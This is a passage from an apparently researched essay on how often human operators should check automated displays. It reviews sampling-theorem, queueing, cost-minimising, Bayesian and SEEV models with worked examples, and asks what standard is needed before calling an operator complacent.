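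Each video arranged the dials differently, and the arrangement affected how often students looked at each dial. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but as low as 0.38 in other arrangements. Students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second in the layout that required the least eye movement, and 0.43 times a second in the one that required the most. They looked at the slowest dial 0.13 times a second when it was in a corner and 0.25 times a second when it was in the middle. The benchmark is the same for every layout, so a person could appear more or less complacent about a gauge depending on where the designer put it.

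The Delft students looked more at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold or moving fast. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. This is good evidence against purely periodic looking. The students had also practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, so they could hardly have learned six bandwidths beforehand. Senders had thought that people needed long experience to learn how each signal behaves. The students did learn a little during the experiment, and the slope rose from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last.

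A likelier explanation is that they noticed fast pointers out of the corner of their eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this in *Expectancy or Salience?* by taking away peripheral vision. They showed 33 students shortened versions of the same videos, once in full and once through a circular window that followed the student's gaze. The window was slightly larger than a dial, so a student looking at one dial could not see the others.

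The slope fell from 0.47 with the full view to 0.095 with the window, so students looked at dials with fast and slow pointers almost equally often. They still looked more at dials whose pointers were near the threshold, perhaps because they stayed on a dial when they saw a crossing coming. The share of crossings they detected fell from 47% to 31%.

The researchers concluded that people rely on both bandwidth and salience (how strongly something catches the eye). The experiment does not settle whether salience matters much more, despite the large drop in slope. Each video lasted a minute and had a new layout, which gave students little chance to learn which dials were fast. Even so, their attention shifted towards the faster dials during each minute, with or without the window. The share of time they spent on each dial also depended more on bandwidth than the number of looks did. With the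 window in place, the slope for time share was still about 40% of its full-view value, compared with 20% for the number of looks. A control-room operator with years at the same panel may rely much more on learned expectations than these students could.

Both Delft studies make it harder to judge a person's monitoring by counting looks. If people can pick up rapid movement without looking directly at a dial, an eye tracker will undercount how often they take in useful information, and looking less often might be sensible. But peripheral vision helps only with failures that make something move, so it would not help someone notice a frozen display, like the radar screens at Miami in 1976.

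### What bandwidth leaves out

Like the MATB participants, most people monitoring a display need to notice trouble rather than reconstruct a signal. Senders and colleagues called watching for a crossed limit "check-reading", and acknowledged that the students in the original four-dial experiment had been doing this instead of reconstruction. They explained that the results fitted the theorem anyway because all the pointers had the same limits and swings of the same size, so the faster ones crossed their limits proportionally more often. A person who looked more at the dials that crossed their limits more often would have produced the same straight line.

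Reconstructing a signal and detecting when it crosses a limit can require different sampling rates when displays have different limits. A pointer that swings rapidly but never comes near its limit has a high Nyquist rate, yet a monitor could safely ignore it. Similarly, the bandwidth of the MATB's pointers does not affect how often someone must look to catch every ten-second malfunction. Reconstruction also uses samples from both before and after a given moment. An engineer with a recording has both, but an operator who must act now has only the samples from earlier looks.

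A person who can see how fast a pointer is moving needs to look at it less often. The theorem requires 2W independent numbers per second, and a look that gives both position and speed supplies two of them, so W looks per second are enough. L. J. Fogel published this result in 1955, in a short note on the sampling theorem. Senders and colleagues cited it to explain why their students looked less at the fast dials. In the example above, the four displays would then take 58% of the monitor's time instead of 116%, if judging speed did not lengthen the looks. The saving is probably smaller for slow displays, because a look may be too short to reveal slow movement.

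Adding the separate requirements of two gauges overstates the load if the gauges usually move together, because a look at one also gives information about the other. Senders's group tested this by making one dial correlate at 0.9 with another. The students took little advantage of the correlation, and only one of the five seemed to notice it. Pilots would presumably do better because they know why their airspeed and altitude are linked, so a total calculated from separate bandwidths is likely to be too high for them.

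The most serious problem for judging complacency is that good automation keeps displays still. If a controller holds the temperature of a chemical reactor so steady that its bandwidth is 0.001 cycles per second, the benchmark requires one look every 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes. If the cooling then fails and the temperature becomes dangerous within two minutes, an operator who follows the benchmark has about one chance in four of looking in time. Better control lowers the bandwidth and so lengthens the interval between required looks, until at a bandwidth of zero the benchmark requires none.

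In the 1966 study, the signal for what should have been the fastest of the six dials failed before filming began. The student looked at the dead dial 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped. According to the sampling theorem, she was right to stop, and even the first 20 looks were unnecessary. But if the signal had returned in the eleventh minute, she would have missed any threshold crossing until the movement caught her eye. The theorem assumes that the bandwidth is known and constant, whereas people monitor automation because the bandwidth might change.

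Using the bandwidth of the failed system instead does not solve the problem. If the reactor's temperature would vary at up to 0.02 cycles per second once the cooling failed, the benchmark would require a look every 25 seconds, all day, even if the cooling failed only once in ten years. The working system's bandwidth gives far too few looks for a dangerous failure, and the failed system's probably gives far too many for a rare one, because neither depends on how likely the failure is or how much harm it would do.

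Senders and colleagues recognized part of the answer. They wrote that a person checking whether a signal is within its limits incurs one penalty for looking and another if the signal is outside them, and that these penalties determine how high the probability of an out-of-limits signal may rise before the person looks again. They did not include such penalties in their experiments, and they believed that people in the laboratory would behave like pilots only once experiments included them.

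## How do failure probability and cost change the best rate?

During the 1960s several engineers redefined the ideal monitor as one that minimises expected loss rather than one that reconstructs a signal. Expected loss is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. This monitor looks at a display only when looking would reduce expected loss by more than it adds.

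Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, noted that most earlier models, including Senders's, treated a dangerous reading as equally serious on every instrument. These models also assigned no penalty to taking a reading or moving the eyes between dials.

### Which instrument comes next

In 1966 Jaime Carbonell proposed a model in which cockpit instruments queue for the pilot's attention. The pilot can look at only one instrument at a time, and each look lasts about a third of a second and delays all the others. The pilot chooses where to look next by comparing the risks of leaving each instrument unseen.

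To use the model, an analyst needs three things for each instrument: a limit beyond which something catastrophic could follow (such as running out of fuel), the cost Cᵢ of crossing it, and a description of how the reading drifts. After a look, the pilot's best guess is the last reading, adjusted for any correction the pilot has made since. Uncertainty about that guess grows with time, because the reading moves at random, the pilot forgets, and the aircraft may have begun a steady drift. The analyst uses this growing uncertainty to calculate the probability Pᵢ that the reading has crossed its limit unseen. The pilot then looks at the instrument with the largest value of

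CᵢPᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)

The fraction Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ) is the odds of trouble, so the rule differs slightly from minimising expected loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the altimeter has crossed its limit, at a cost of 10 units, and a 40% chance that the fuel gauge has crossed its limit, at a cost of 1 unit. The expected losses are 0.5 and 0.4, so a pilot comparing those would look at the altimeter. Carbonell's formula gives 0.53 for the altimeter and 0.67 for the fuel gauge, so his pilot looks at the fuel gauge. Carbonell intended this effect. The odds grow without limit as the probability of trouble approaches certainty, so even an instrument with a low cost of failure eventually takes priority.

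Better automation changes the order by slowing the growth of Pᵢ. If an autopilot holds altitude more steadily, the pilot waits longer before looking at the altimeter. How much longer depends on the rest of the panel, because the other instruments also need looks. There is no formula for the resulting rate, so an analyst has to simulate the whole panel and count the looks. Baron and Kleinman thought the flexibility of Carbonell's model made it much more complex, but they credited his simulation with a realistic result. The simulated pilot looked at regular intervals only when the task was easy and the readings varied little, and looked more irregularly as the task got harder.

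Carbonell's group later reported that the simulation agreed well with the eye movements of pilots in a flight trainer. This supports the model as a description of pilots, but not as a standard for judging them. The group had suggested that an analyst could find the costs by choosing the values that best reproduced a pilot's looking. This method would assign a low cost of running out of fuel to a pilot who neglects the fuel gauge, so the neglect wouldn't count as under-sampling. To detect under-sampling, an analyst has to set the costs without using the pilot's behaviour.

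### How long to wait

Carbonell's model gives the order in which to look at instruments. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) calculated how long a supervisor should wait between readings if they reset a machine's controls after each one. The calculation uses the supervisor's beliefs about how the process varies, the payoff from each combination of process state and control setting, and the cost of a reading.

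The method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, calculates the value of a reading before it is taken. For each possible reading, the supervisor works out the best control setting and the payoff it would bring. The value of the next reading is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each reading, minus the payoff from acting without a new reading. The longer the supervisor has waited, the more out of date the last reading is and the more a new one is worth. The main assumption is that the supervisor knows how the process behaves and makes the best use of each reading.

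In an invented example, the quantity that the supervisor must match varies around its average with a variance of 1. The supervisor loses one unit per second for each unit of squared difference between that quantity and the control setting. The autocorrelation falls as e^(−t/20), with t in seconds. Just after a reading the setting is exactly right and the loss is zero. It then rises as 1 − e^(−t/10), towards the 1 unit per second lost by someone who never looks and leaves the control at the average. If each reading costs c and the supervisor takes one every T seconds, the average loss per second is

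[c + T − 10(1 − e^(−T/10))]/T

The best interval between readings is 5.3 seconds when a reading costs 1 unit, 17 seconds when it costs 5, and 39 seconds when it costs 9. A single reading can never save more than 10 units, however long the supervisor relies on it, so the best policy is never to look when a reading costs 10 or more.

Making the process steadier lengthens the best interval between readings, as does raising the cost of each reading. With a reading cost of 1 unit, halving the variance lengthens the best interval from 5.3 to 8.2 seconds, and once the variance falls to a tenth of its original value, the supervisor should stop looking altogether. People may not follow such advice. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) gave participants a related prediction task, and the participants tended to avoid long intervals that the best strategy required.

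### Where the cost of a look comes from

An analyst using Sheridan's procedure has to supply the cost of a look. In most monitoring work, though, a look at a gauge has a cost only because the person is not watching something else. Baron and Kleinman built this into their model by deriving the cost of a look from the rest of the task.

Baron and Kleinman model an operator who controls a vehicle using several instruments. While looking straight at one instrument, the operator still sees the others from the corner of the eye, but less accurately. The operator's knowledge is represented by a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate by giving more weight to accurate measurements than to noisy ones. The model's inputs are the vehicle's response to its controls, the strength of outside disturbances such as gusts, the accuracy of direct and peripheral vision, the time needed to shift the eyes, and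 the relative importance of errors on each instrument. From these, the model calculates how long the operator should take to scan all the instruments and how much of that time each one should get.

The simplest case has two identical instruments. The operator's expected squared error about one of them, s, changes as

ds/dt = w − s²/v

where w is the strength of the disturbances and v is the noise in what the operator sees. Baron and Kleinman set w at 0.2, and v at 0.05 for direct vision and 1 for peripheral vision. An operator who stared at one instrument would know it with an expected squared error that settled at 0.1, while the error on the other would climb to about 0.45. Switching back and forth keeps both errors down, but each shift of the eyes takes a tenth of a second, during which the operator sees neither instrument well. The best compromise was to scan both instruments every 1.1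 seconds. Two shifts take up 0.2 seconds of that, which leaves 0.45 seconds for each instrument.

Stronger disturbances shortened the best scan. As errors on the second instrument mattered less, the operator spent less time on it. The operator stopped looking at it directly before its importance reached zero, because a slightly better reading was no longer worth the time lost in moving the eyes. Much the same happened when one of the two controlled systems became far more stable than the other. So an attentive operator may never look directly at an instrument that still matters a little, if peripheral vision supplies enough information.

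Baron and Kleinman assumed that well-trained, well-motivated people behave almost optimally within their physical limits. They had not yet tested the looking part of the model, and they chose the noise values arbitrarily. An earlier experiment on two-instrument tracking had found scans of 2.5 to 3 seconds, but its signals changed more slowly, so they did not count the difference against the model. They expected that they might have to choose noise values to fit people's behaviour. As with Carbonell's fitted costs, nobody could then use the model to show that those people looked too seldom.

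All three models concern readings that drift or fluctuate, so the last reading gives the monitor some idea of when a problem might occur. Automation can also fail without warning. A pump controller may hold a tank at the right level until it stops working. After a normal reading, the monitor can estimate the chance that the controller has since failed only from the failure rate and the time since that reading.

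### Faults that persist until someone looks

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with equipment that can fail silently, such as a standby generator. Kaio and Osaki (1988) explained that frequent inspection is expensive but infrequent inspection leaves a failed system down for longer, so the best policy minimises the expected total of the two costs. They called a policy by Barlow and colleagues the most famous solution. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives a standard version, in which each check has a fixed cost and an undetected failure costs a fixed amount per unit of time until the next check. This version assumes that checks take no time and do not affect the chance of failure.

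The same reasoning gives a rule for a person watching automation. Suppose the person looks every T seconds, and failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per second. Each look costs c units and reveals any failure present. A failure lasts until the next look and costs k units for each second it lasts.

Looking costs c/T per second. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts T/2 seconds before the person sees it, and costs kT/2. Since failures occur λ times per second, the total cost per second is

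c/T + λkT/2

Looking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when its slope, −c/T² + λk/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λk))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the person loses as much by looking as by finding failures late.

In this invented example, a look costs 1 unit, an undetected failure costs half a unit per second, and the automation fails once every 600 seconds on average. The best interval between looks is √2,400, or about 49 seconds. The derivation assumes failures are rare enough that at most one is likely between looks. The textbook's full formula for the expected cost of one failure, which doesn't make that assumption, gives 48 seconds.

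Suppose an experimenter scores any response later than ten seconds as a miss. A person who looks every 49 seconds will respond in time only to failures that begin in the ten seconds before a look, which is 10/49 of them, or about 20%. Someone monitoring optimally would therefore appear to miss four failures in five. The constant-reliability group in the MATB experiment caught more, about 33%, but their faults cleared after ten seconds and so call for a different rule.

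Making failures four times rarer doubles the best interval between looks, to 98 seconds, and halves the share of failures that the person catches within ten seconds, to about 10%. Under this rule, better automation should lead people to look less often and to respond late to a larger share of the remaining failures. The number of late responses still falls, from about 4.8 an hour to about 1.35, because the number of failures falls from six an hour to 1.5.

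The failure rate may also change during a shift. For many kinds of equipment that wear out, the best schedule in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* has shorter and shorter intervals between checks. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* approximates frequent checks as a continuous flow whose rate can vary. Under the rule above, this means that someone should look twice as often while the automation is four times as likely to fail, perhaps during a storm or just after a software change. The same paper also gives a schedule for someone who does not know the probability of failure, chosen to make the worst possible case as good as it can be. The MATB participants started in roughly this position, knowing only that the automation was not completely reliable.

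### A flat optimum

Missing the best interval by a moderate amount raises the total cost only a little. If a person's interval is r times the best one, the total cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. The table shows this for the same invented values, with one failure every 600 seconds.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Cost of late detection, per hour | Total | Failures caught within ten seconds |
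|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 147 | 37 | 184 | 41% |
| 49 seconds (best) | 73 | 73 | 147 | 20% |
| 98 seconds | 37 | 147 | 184 | 10% |
| 196 seconds | 18 | 294 | 312 | 5% |

Looking at half or twice the best rate raises the total cost by only 25%, and any interval from about 33 to 73 seconds keeps the cost within 9% of the minimum. But the share of failures caught within ten seconds halves each time the interval doubles, so an experimenter who compares people by that score will see large differences between monitors whose total costs are almost equal.

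A flat optimum is also hard to learn from experience. A person in this example meets about six failures an hour, at unpredictable times, and would need many hours to notice that one interval had a slightly lower cost than another. But the flatness also makes an analyst's errors less serious. An analyst who overestimates the failure rate by a factor of four will recommend an interval half as long as it should be, and following that advice will raise the cost by only 25%. This increase is small only as a proportion, and it may matter a great deal if the costs are injuries.

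Looking at irregular intervals can add more cost than looking at the wrong average rate. If looks come at random moments, T seconds apart on average, a failure lasts an average of T seconds before the next look, instead of the T/2 it would last with regular looks, because failures are more likely to fall in the longer gaps. A person who looks at random, once every 49 seconds on average, has a 50% higher cost than one who looks exactly every 49 seconds. A random looker does best by looking every 35 seconds on average, but the cost is still 41% higher than with the best regular schedule.

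### Faults that disappear

The square-root rule holds only if a late look is better than none. In the MATB, a late look had no value because the malfunction had already cleared. Suppose a fault is visible for D seconds, and missing it costs M units no matter when it began.

A person who looks every D seconds catches every fault, so looking more often than that adds cost and no benefit. A person who looks less often catches a share D/T of the faults and misses the rest. The total cost per second is then

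c/T + λM(1 − D/T), which equals λM + (c − λMD)/T

The best interval T is either D or as long as possible, depending on whether λMD is larger than c. If λMD is larger, the last term is negative, and the cost keeps falling as the person looks more often, until T reaches D. If λMD is smaller, the last term is positive, and the person does best by never looking.

Each look gives the person a chance to catch any fault that began in the previous D seconds. The probability of such a fault is about λD and catching it saves M, so the look is worth λMD. As long as looks are at least D seconds apart, each is worth the same, so if the first is worth taking, all the others are too. But with a persistent fault, each extra look shortens the delays by less than the one before, so eventually another look isn't worth taking.

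In another invented case, a failure lasts ten seconds, missing it costs 100 units and a look costs 1. If there is one failure every 600 seconds, λMD is 1.67, which is more than the cost of a look, so the person should look every ten seconds. That costs 360 units an hour, compared with 480 for looking every 20 seconds and 600 for never looking. If there is one failure every 2,400 seconds, λMD is 0.42, which is less than the cost of a look. The person should then ignore the display, because never looking costs 150 units an hour and looking every ten seconds still costs 360.

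The best policy switches from never checking to checking every ten seconds when failures reach one every 1,000 seconds. At that rate, both policies cost 360 units an hour, so a person who catches every fault does no better than one who catches none.

This rule may help explain why people in the MATB's constant-reliability condition had similar detection patterns whether their automation failed often or rarely. If both failure rates were on the same side of the switch, the best policy was the same for both groups, so they had no reason to check at different rates. But following that policy would have meant catching every fault or none, and people in this condition caught about a third. A group could average a third if some members checked constantly and the others hardly looked. Individual scores clustered near 0% and 100% would support this explanation, and scores clustered around 33% would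 count against it.

A moderate rate of looking can still be best if people cannot keep to a regular schedule. When looks come at random, some faults get two looks and others get none, so extra looks bring diminishing returns. The share of faults missed is e^(−D/T), and the best average interval is

T = D/ln(λMD/c)

as long as λMD is larger than c. With one failure every 600 seconds, this gives an average of one look every 20 seconds and a detection rate of 40%. A regular schedule of one look every ten seconds would be cheaper and would catch everything. Whether a monitor who looks every 20 seconds is eutactic therefore depends on whether the standard allows for the irregularity of human looking. An analyst who assumes perfect timing will call that person complacent.

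### Should people look less at better automation?

The table applies the three rules to automation of increasing reliability, with the same invented costs as before.

| Average time between failures | Persistent fault, regular looks | Ten-second fault, regular looks | Ten-second fault, random looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | every 35 seconds | every 10 seconds | every 8 seconds on average |
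| 600 seconds | every 49 seconds | every 10 seconds | every 20 seconds on average |
| 900 seconds | every 60 seconds | every 10 seconds | every 95 seconds on average |
| 1,200 seconds | every 69 seconds | never | never |
| 2,400 seconds | every 98 seconds | never | never |

As reliability improves, the best rate of checking for a persistent fault declines gradually. Someone who checks for brief faults on a regular schedule should keep the same rate until reliability reaches a certain level, then stop checking. Someone who checks for them at random moments should reduce the rate steeply as reliability improves, and eventually stop.

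The older models also differ in how the best rate changes as failures become rarer. The Nyquist rate does not depend on the failure rate, so it changes only if better automation also changes how fast the display moves. In Sheridan's model, looking declines gradually and then stops, because a single reading has only limited value. Direct looks can also stop in Baron and Kleinman's model, because peripheral vision still supplies some information and the eyes take time to move. In Carbonell's model, looking never stops, because an instrument that the pilot ignores for long enough becomes almost certain to need attention. In Bagheri and Jamieson's cost model of the MATB, the best strategy is the same at every reliability they considered. This result is less surprising given that a rule for brief faults can give the same answer over a wide range of failure rates.

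A single system, such as a chemical reactor whose cooling sometimes fails, can show all of these patterns. Suppose each second without cooling costs half a unit in spoiled product, and after two minutes the reactor suffers damage that costs 10,000 units. A look costs 1 unit. While failures happen more than once an hour, the square-root rule applies, and the best interval between looks lengthens as the cooling becomes more reliable. At one failure an hour, the best interval reaches two minutes. It stays there until failures become rarer than about one in 14 days, because any longer gap would allow some failures to damage the reactor. Beyond that point, routine looks cost more than the damage they prevent.

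The failure rate at which looking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how much the damage costs. If the damage cost ten million units instead of 10,000, looking every two minutes would remain the best policy until failures were rarer than one in 38 years. An operator might therefore be right to look just as often after the cooling became a hundred times more reliable, or to look half as often after a much smaller improvement. Finding that people look equally often at reliable and unreliable automation is evidence of poor monitoring only if the best interval differs between the two.

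## What must be specified before a looking rate can be judged?

Every model of how often an operator should look needs numbers from an analyst, who must decide whose losses to count, what the operator should have believed about the automation, which human limits to allow for, and what counts as a look. Reasonable analysts can differ on all of these, and their choices can determine whether the same operator is judged complacent, eutactic or sceptical.

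### Whose costs?

In an invented example, an operator at a water treatment works does paperwork while automation controls the dose of a chemical. The dosing goes wrong once every 100 hours on average, and stays wrong until the operator looks. Each look costs £1 in lost time. An hour of wrong dosing costs the operator £50 in lost bonus and the employer £200 in wasted chemical. It also does £1,600 of damage to a river, which the employer does not pay for. The square-root rule for persistent faults gives a different best interval between looks depending on which of these costs are counted.

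| Losses counted | Loss per hour of undetected failure | Best interval between looks |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's | £50 | 2 hours |
| The employer's | £200 | 1 hour |
| The employer's and the public's | £1,800 | 20 minutes |

An operator who looks once an hour is sceptical by the first standard, eutactic by the second and complacent by the third. People who live by the river could fairly call this operator negligent, even though the operator looks at twice the rate the bonus scheme rewards.

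Pay can make these standards agree. If the operator lost £1,800 for each hour of wrong dosing, looking every 20 minutes would be in the operator's own interest. Instructions can also set costs, usually without stating them. An employer who tells the operator to look every half-hour is behaving as if an hour of wrong dosing cost £800, because that is the loss at which the rule gives 30 minutes. If the same employer assigns so much paperwork that the operator can look only every two hours, the workload implies a loss of £50 an hour. The operator then has two conflicting standards, and an investigator should not pick the stricter one after an accident. Some experimenters avoid the problem by treating a check of everything as the norm, which assumes that looking costs nothing.

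Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, wrote that costs and payoffs can come from a system's specifications, from operators' own estimates, or from both. He quoted the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who explained that laboratory studies rarely face this difficulty because their tasks have a definite goal, specific instructions and small artificial payoffs. An operator at work often gets only a vague overall criterion and has to infer the detailed goals.

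An experimenter can at least make the penalties explicit. Eisma and colleagues describe three small experiments by Fleetwood, who gave participants different numbers of points for detecting different out-of-bounds pointers and made them wait before they could see a new dial. Both the points and the delay affected how long people looked at each dial. Points give an analyst a defensible standard because participants know what each detection is worth, which the MATB participants did not.

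It is probably fairest to judge an operator by the costs that the employer made clear beforehand. An analyst judging whether the works is safe should also include harm to the river, whatever the operator knew.

### What should the operator have believed?

The failure rate depends first on what counts as a failure. Moray's 1980 paper defines it as a permanent change that keeps a system's outputs outside their desired range for long enough to require outside help. The MATB's malfunctions would not qualify, because they cleared on their own after ten seconds. Counting only broken autopilots, however, would leave out the event that the crew of the Boeing 747 near San Francisco most needed to anticipate, because their autopilot kept working until it could no longer correct the swing. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) discusses the limits that the concept of automation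 failure reaches as analysts draw system boundaries more widely.

After settling on a definition, the analyst must still choose among three rates: the true rate, the rate the operator was told, and the rate a good learner would infer from experience.

Bayesian statistics gives a simple version of the good learner. The learner starts with a belief worth *a* failures in *b* hours, which statisticians represent with a gamma distribution. After seeing *n* failures in *t* hours, the learner expects a rate of

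(a + n)/(b + t)

Suppose the treatment operator starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in 10 hours, or 0.1 per hour. After 90 hours without a failure, the expected rate is 1/100, or 0.01 per hour. Under the square-root rule, this tenfold fall lengthens the best interval between looks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If we count the full £1,800 loss, the interval grows from 6.3 minutes to 20. An observer would see the operator looking less often at a system that had not changed and might call it growing complacency, but the operator would be responding correctly to the evidence.

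How far the interval should grow depends on how firmly the operator held the original belief. A belief equivalent to having seen ten failures in 100 hours also gives an initial rate of 0.1 per hour, but after the same 90 hours the rate falls only to 10/190, or 0.053, and the best interval grows to 8.7 minutes. Two operators with the same initial expectation and the same experience could therefore both be correct even if one's interval is more than twice as long as the other's.

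The 90 hours count in full only if the operator would have noticed any failure that occurred. If failures clear by themselves and the operator catches a third of them, 90 hours without a visible failure count as only 30 hours of evidence, and the expected rate should be 1/40, or 0.025. An operator who forgets this correction will believe the automation is more reliable than the evidence supports. The operator then looks less and sees fewer failures, which seems to confirm the belief. This is a real monitoring error, which a trainer could correct by telling operators about the failures they missed.

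Experience can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly. National Academies slides from 2021 describe a very rare automation failure that affects 0.1% of a population and so never happens to the typical user. More common failures can mislead in the same way. Suppose the dosing fails 0.04 times an hour, as the employer's records show, while the manual gives a rate of 0.0025. About one operator in 37 would work 90 hours without seeing a failure. With the full loss, the best interval between looks is 10 minutes at the recorded rate, 20 minutes at the rate this lucky operator has inferred, and 40 minutes at the manual's rate. An operator who looks every 20 minutes is therefore complacent if judged by the records, eutactic if judged by experience, and sceptical if judged by the manual.

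It would be unfair to judge the operator by records that only the employer has seen, but the employer can fairly be judged by them because it could have corrected the manual.

### The first-failure effect

If people learn from experience, they should look less often before they have seen a failure than after. Researchers have reported that people miss the first failure more often than later ones (the first-failure effect), but the evidence is mixed.

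*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 48% of events that were the first or only surprise in an experiment, and 29% of later ones. The miss rate for events outside the window was 50% for first events and 23% for later ones, while for events inside the cockpit it was 41% in both cases.

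The Bayesian learner would produce much of the difference outside the window. If the learner's original belief carried as much weight as one observed failure, the first failure doubles the expected failure rate, however long it took to arrive. Under the square-root rule, the learner should then look 41% more often. If regular looks had been catching half the events in time, they would now catch 71%, and the share missed would fall from 50% to 29%. This calculation assumes that the pilots found out about the first event even when they missed it, and that the square-root rule suits events as varied as these. But it shows that a large first-failure effect can occur without any complacency before the first failure.

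The effect may also be smaller than the figures suggest. Studies of first events outside the window more often gave pilots a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the intended flight path and tends to hold pilots' attention inside the cockpit. Pilots using it missed 55% of highly surprising outside events, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that this imbalance had probably inflated the first-failure figure. They were surprised to find no difference inside the cockpit, and suspected that other differences between the sets of studies had hidden an effect there. That is possible, but such differences could also have helped to create the effect outside the cockpit.

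Wickens and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect with a computer model of noticing. They set the pilot's expectation of an event to zero for first events and slightly above zero for later ones, but the model still underestimated the difference. One of their explanations was that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the person has not yet realised that a failure can happen.

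This would matter a great deal for diagnosing complacency. Under the square-root rule, the Bayesian learner always keeps looking occasionally, because no number of uneventful hours brings its expected failure rate down to zero, whereas someone who has ruled out failure stops looking. Both may miss the first failure, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by recording how often they looked before it.

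### The SEEV model

Costs and beliefs would be enough to judge a machine that could look anywhere instantly and forget nothing. People have to move their eyes, and bright or moving things distract them. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and others developed from 2001, predicts where people look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the probability of attending to an area as

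P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the area, and the small letters are the weights the person gives each factor. S is salience, which is high for a flashing light. EF is the effort of moving attention to the area, which Gore and colleagues calculated from its angle to the person's current line of sight. EX is expectancy, which analysts represent by the area's bandwidth or event rate. V is the value of the information there, or the consequences of missing it.

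To calculate an area's value, an analyst multiplies its relevance to each task by the importance of that task, and adds the results. In one cockpit example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, with a relevance of 0.4, so its value is 0.08, about a sixth of the window's. If the analyst had considered the two tasks equally important, the values would have been 0.35 and 0.20, and the window's would have been less than twice the display's.

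The full model describes what people do, including their weaknesses. To turn it into a standard, researchers usually keep only expectancy and value, because a gauge's importance does not depend on whether it flashes or is awkward to see. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, treated this reduced version as a "gold standard" for 61 anaesthesiologists who put a simulated patient to sleep while wearing eye trackers.

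Expectancy and value both belong in an optimal monitor, but adding them, as SEEV does, is questionable. Models that minimise expected loss multiply the probability of trouble by the loss it would cause, so a gauge that moves constantly but never matters gets no looks. In SEEV, the same gauge still attracts attention because it moves. Using bandwidth for expectancy also brings back a problem with the sampling theorem, since a display that good automation keeps steady has an expectancy of zero. Eisma and colleagues noted that the terms also overlap, because fast pointers are more salient and people may assume they are more important.

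The model describes how people divide their looking time well. Wickens and colleagues report that it explained more than 90% of the variance in pilots' division of looking time in studies of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. Among the anaesthesiologists, the reduced version's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the average division of looking time, equivalent to about 61% of the variance.

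Close agreement with the model is much weaker evidence that people looked often enough. While inserting a breathing tube, the anaesthesiologists spent over 90% of their time looking at the patient and about 0.6% looking at the monitoring equipment. Only 13 of the 61 noticed that the patient's heart rate had fallen from 74 to 51 beats a minute. Yet every anaesthesiologist scored at least 0.79 for agreement with the model during this phase, and those with higher scores were only slightly more aware of the patient's condition (correlation 0.26).

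Recommended and actual looking times can correlate highly when one area dominates, even if another area is neglected. Suppose a model recommends 70% of looking time for the patient, 20% for the monitors, 10% for drugs and equipment, and none for paperwork. A doctor who gives them 92%, 1%, 7% and 0% neglects the monitors almost completely, but the correlation is still 0.96. To detect under-sampling, an analyst has to compare the recommended and actual figures for the display in question. Even that comparison doesn't show how often the doctor looks, because the figures are shares of time. A share of 10% could mean six one-second looks a minute or a single six-second look, which leaves a gap of almost a minute.

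### Which human limits count?

Leaving effort out of the standard altogether seems too strict, because moving the eyes takes time that even a conscientious operator cannot recover. Baron and Kleinman's ideal operator lost a tenth of a second whenever the eyes moved between instruments. Disliking the movement, however, is an excuse for looking less often only if the analyst has chosen to include the operator's comfort in the standard.

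Wickens (2014), in *Effort in Human Factors Performance and Decision Making*, reviewed eight areas in which effort shapes behaviour, including looking, switching between tasks and getting access to information. Switching can easily disrupt performance more than the look does. If a one-second look at a gauge is followed by three seconds of poor tracking while the person recovers, the total disruption is perhaps four times what one would estimate from eye-tracking data. Under the square-root rule, this doubles the best interval between looks. An experimenter can check for this disruption by measuring tracking error in the seconds after each look.

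Allowing for a person's limits can make the standard stricter, because someone who forgets readings must check slow displays more often. The analyst might reasonably expect the person to write readings down, but only if the job leaves time for it.

A workable test is whether a trained and willing person could avoid the limit in the conditions of the job. Without such a test, the analyst could make any behaviour look optimal by adding another limit, just as Carbonell's fitted costs would have done for any pilot. Effort is one limit to invoke cautiously, because Lee, Clement and Anderson (2023) found that people searching a display sometimes default to strategies that are neither the most efficient nor the least effortful. In those cases, effort cannot explain the shortfall.

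Effort may also depend on belief. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) relates changes in effort during a vigilance task to the context the person infers. If an operator tries less hard because they think a failure is impossible, an analyst who treats the low effort as a fixed limit excuses the belief that caused it.

### What counts as a look?

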